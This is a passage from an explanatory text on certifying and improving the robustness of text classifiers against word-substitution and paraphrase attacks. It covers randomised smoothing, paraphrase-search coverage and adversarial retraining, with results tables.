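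This limit doesn't require submodularity or a value for γ, and measuring the single gains takes only one query per candidate. Finding a small enough τ for the whole network is difficult, though. Bouri and colleagues' formula for the LSTM covers one step of reading, so a developer would have to combine the bounds across all the words between two changes, and the combined bound could be very loose.

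### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the original one. As *CluCERT* (2025) defines it, the smoothed classifier creates many random variations of a text, runs the original classifier on each, and outputs the most common label. *CluCERT* masks some words at random and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, while a simpler version leaves the gaps unfilled.

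Suppose each variation keeps ten random words of a 100-word review and masks the other 90. If an attacker changes three words, about 27% of the variations will contain at least one of them, and the rest will be unchanged. If the correct label originally won 80% of the variations, it must still win at least about 53%, so no three changes can flip the majority. With four changes, about 35% of the variations could be affected. The correct label is then guaranteed only about 45%, so the certificate fails.

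Here the attacker may use any words, not just listed synonyms. The original network can be of any type, since the argument depends only on the random masking. But the developer has to estimate the 80% by running the classifier on many variations, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

Removing or replacing so many words can also destroy the information the classifier needs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) measures this for a classifier that reads a text prompt and an image. The table shows the classifier's accuracy as the share of randomly replaced text rises, with no noise added to the image.

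| Share of text replaced | Whole prompt | Only words added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 25% | 32.4% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 88.8% |

When the attacker can change any part of the prompt, replacing a quarter of the text makes the classifier wrong about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy stays high if the attacker can only add words at the end, because the original prompt remains intact, but a certificate for that case does not cover synonym swaps inside the text.

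*AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion and adapts the deletion rate. Longer texts can lose more words before the classifier makes mistakes, so a higher rate suits them better. A 300-word review may still be clearly negative with half its words missing, while a seven-word review could lose the only word that shows the writer's opinion.

### How many paraphrases a search would have to try

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari examine when a failed search over whole paraphrases can count as evidence of robustness. They treat the paraphrases near a sentence as points in a continuous space, where distance measures the change in meaning, and approximate the classifier as linear nearby. A failed search then rules out changes of label if the paraphrases it tried are close enough together to cover the space. If the gaps are at most a tenth of the permitted distance, the search certifies the label for paraphrases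 within 80% of that distance.

The number of paraphrases needed to cover the possible meanings grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the meaning can shift. If the paraphrases are spaced a tenth of the range apart, each extra direction multiplies the number by roughly ten. A search guided by the direction that changes the score most needs far fewer, but it must be able to produce real sentences that shift the meaning in that direction.

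Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested how often paraphrasing a sentence changes the label it gets from FinBERT, a version of BERT that labels the sentiment of financial news. They generated paraphrases of 185 sentences, with a median of 35 usable ones per sentence. Trying four paraphrases per sentence flipped about 11% of the labels, trying 25 flipped 31%, and trying all of them flipped 39%. Their linear approximation predicted flips for about 97% of the sentences.

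The search found flips in 39% of the sentences, while the approximation predicted them in 97%. Part of this gap arose because the approximation predicted flips too readily, as paraphrases had to move further from the original than it predicted. The search probably missed some flips too, since the paraphrases left most of the important direction uncovered and the number of flips was still rising as the search tried more of them. The approximation was better at ranking sentences by vulnerability. Given one sentence with a flip within the median distance and one without, it ranked the vulnerable one higher about 91% of the time.

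### Retraining on the texts that flip

Developers can also use successful attacks to improve the classifier. Lei and colleagues attacked a random 20% of their training texts, added the altered versions to the training data with their correct labels, and retrained the networks. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining.

| Classifier and data | Unaltered texts, before | Unaltered texts, after | Under attack, before | Under attack, after |
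|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, news | 93.3% | 94.5% | 16.5% | 32.7% |
| LSTM, emails | 99.7% | 99.5% | 31.1% | 50.1% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 96.4% | 97.3% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| CNN, news | 93.1% | 93.8% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| CNN, emails | 99.1% | 99.2% | 48.6% | 54.2% |
| CNN, Yelp | 93.6% | 94.9% | 23.1% | 44.4% |

Retraining improved accuracy under attack in all six cases and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered texts in five. But it recovered only 8–30% of the accuracy the attack had removed. The LSTM for news still got two-thirds of the attacked articles wrong.

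Even the improved figures are upper limits on robustness, because they count every failed search as a correct prediction. Retraining may also make flips harder to find without removing them. The word search ranks positions by gradient, so if retraining shrinks the gradients at the vulnerable words, the search may try other positions and fail. Attacking the retrained network with a search that doesn't use gradients would help show whether this had happened.

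Later forms of adversarial training build attacks into every stage of training instead of adding one batch of altered texts. Some use faster white-box attacks, while others train on the whole region of word-vector space around a word and its synonyms. According to Bouri and colleagues, these methods are still much slower than ordinary training and give no formal guarantee of robustness.

A newer test, in *AdaptDel*, also found that adversarial training gives incomplete protection. It compared smoothed classifiers with one trained by FreeLB, an adversarial training method, under five attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack. On a news dataset and a spam dataset, all the smoothed classifiers were highly robust, but the FreeLB classifier remained vulnerable to some of the word-substitution attacks.
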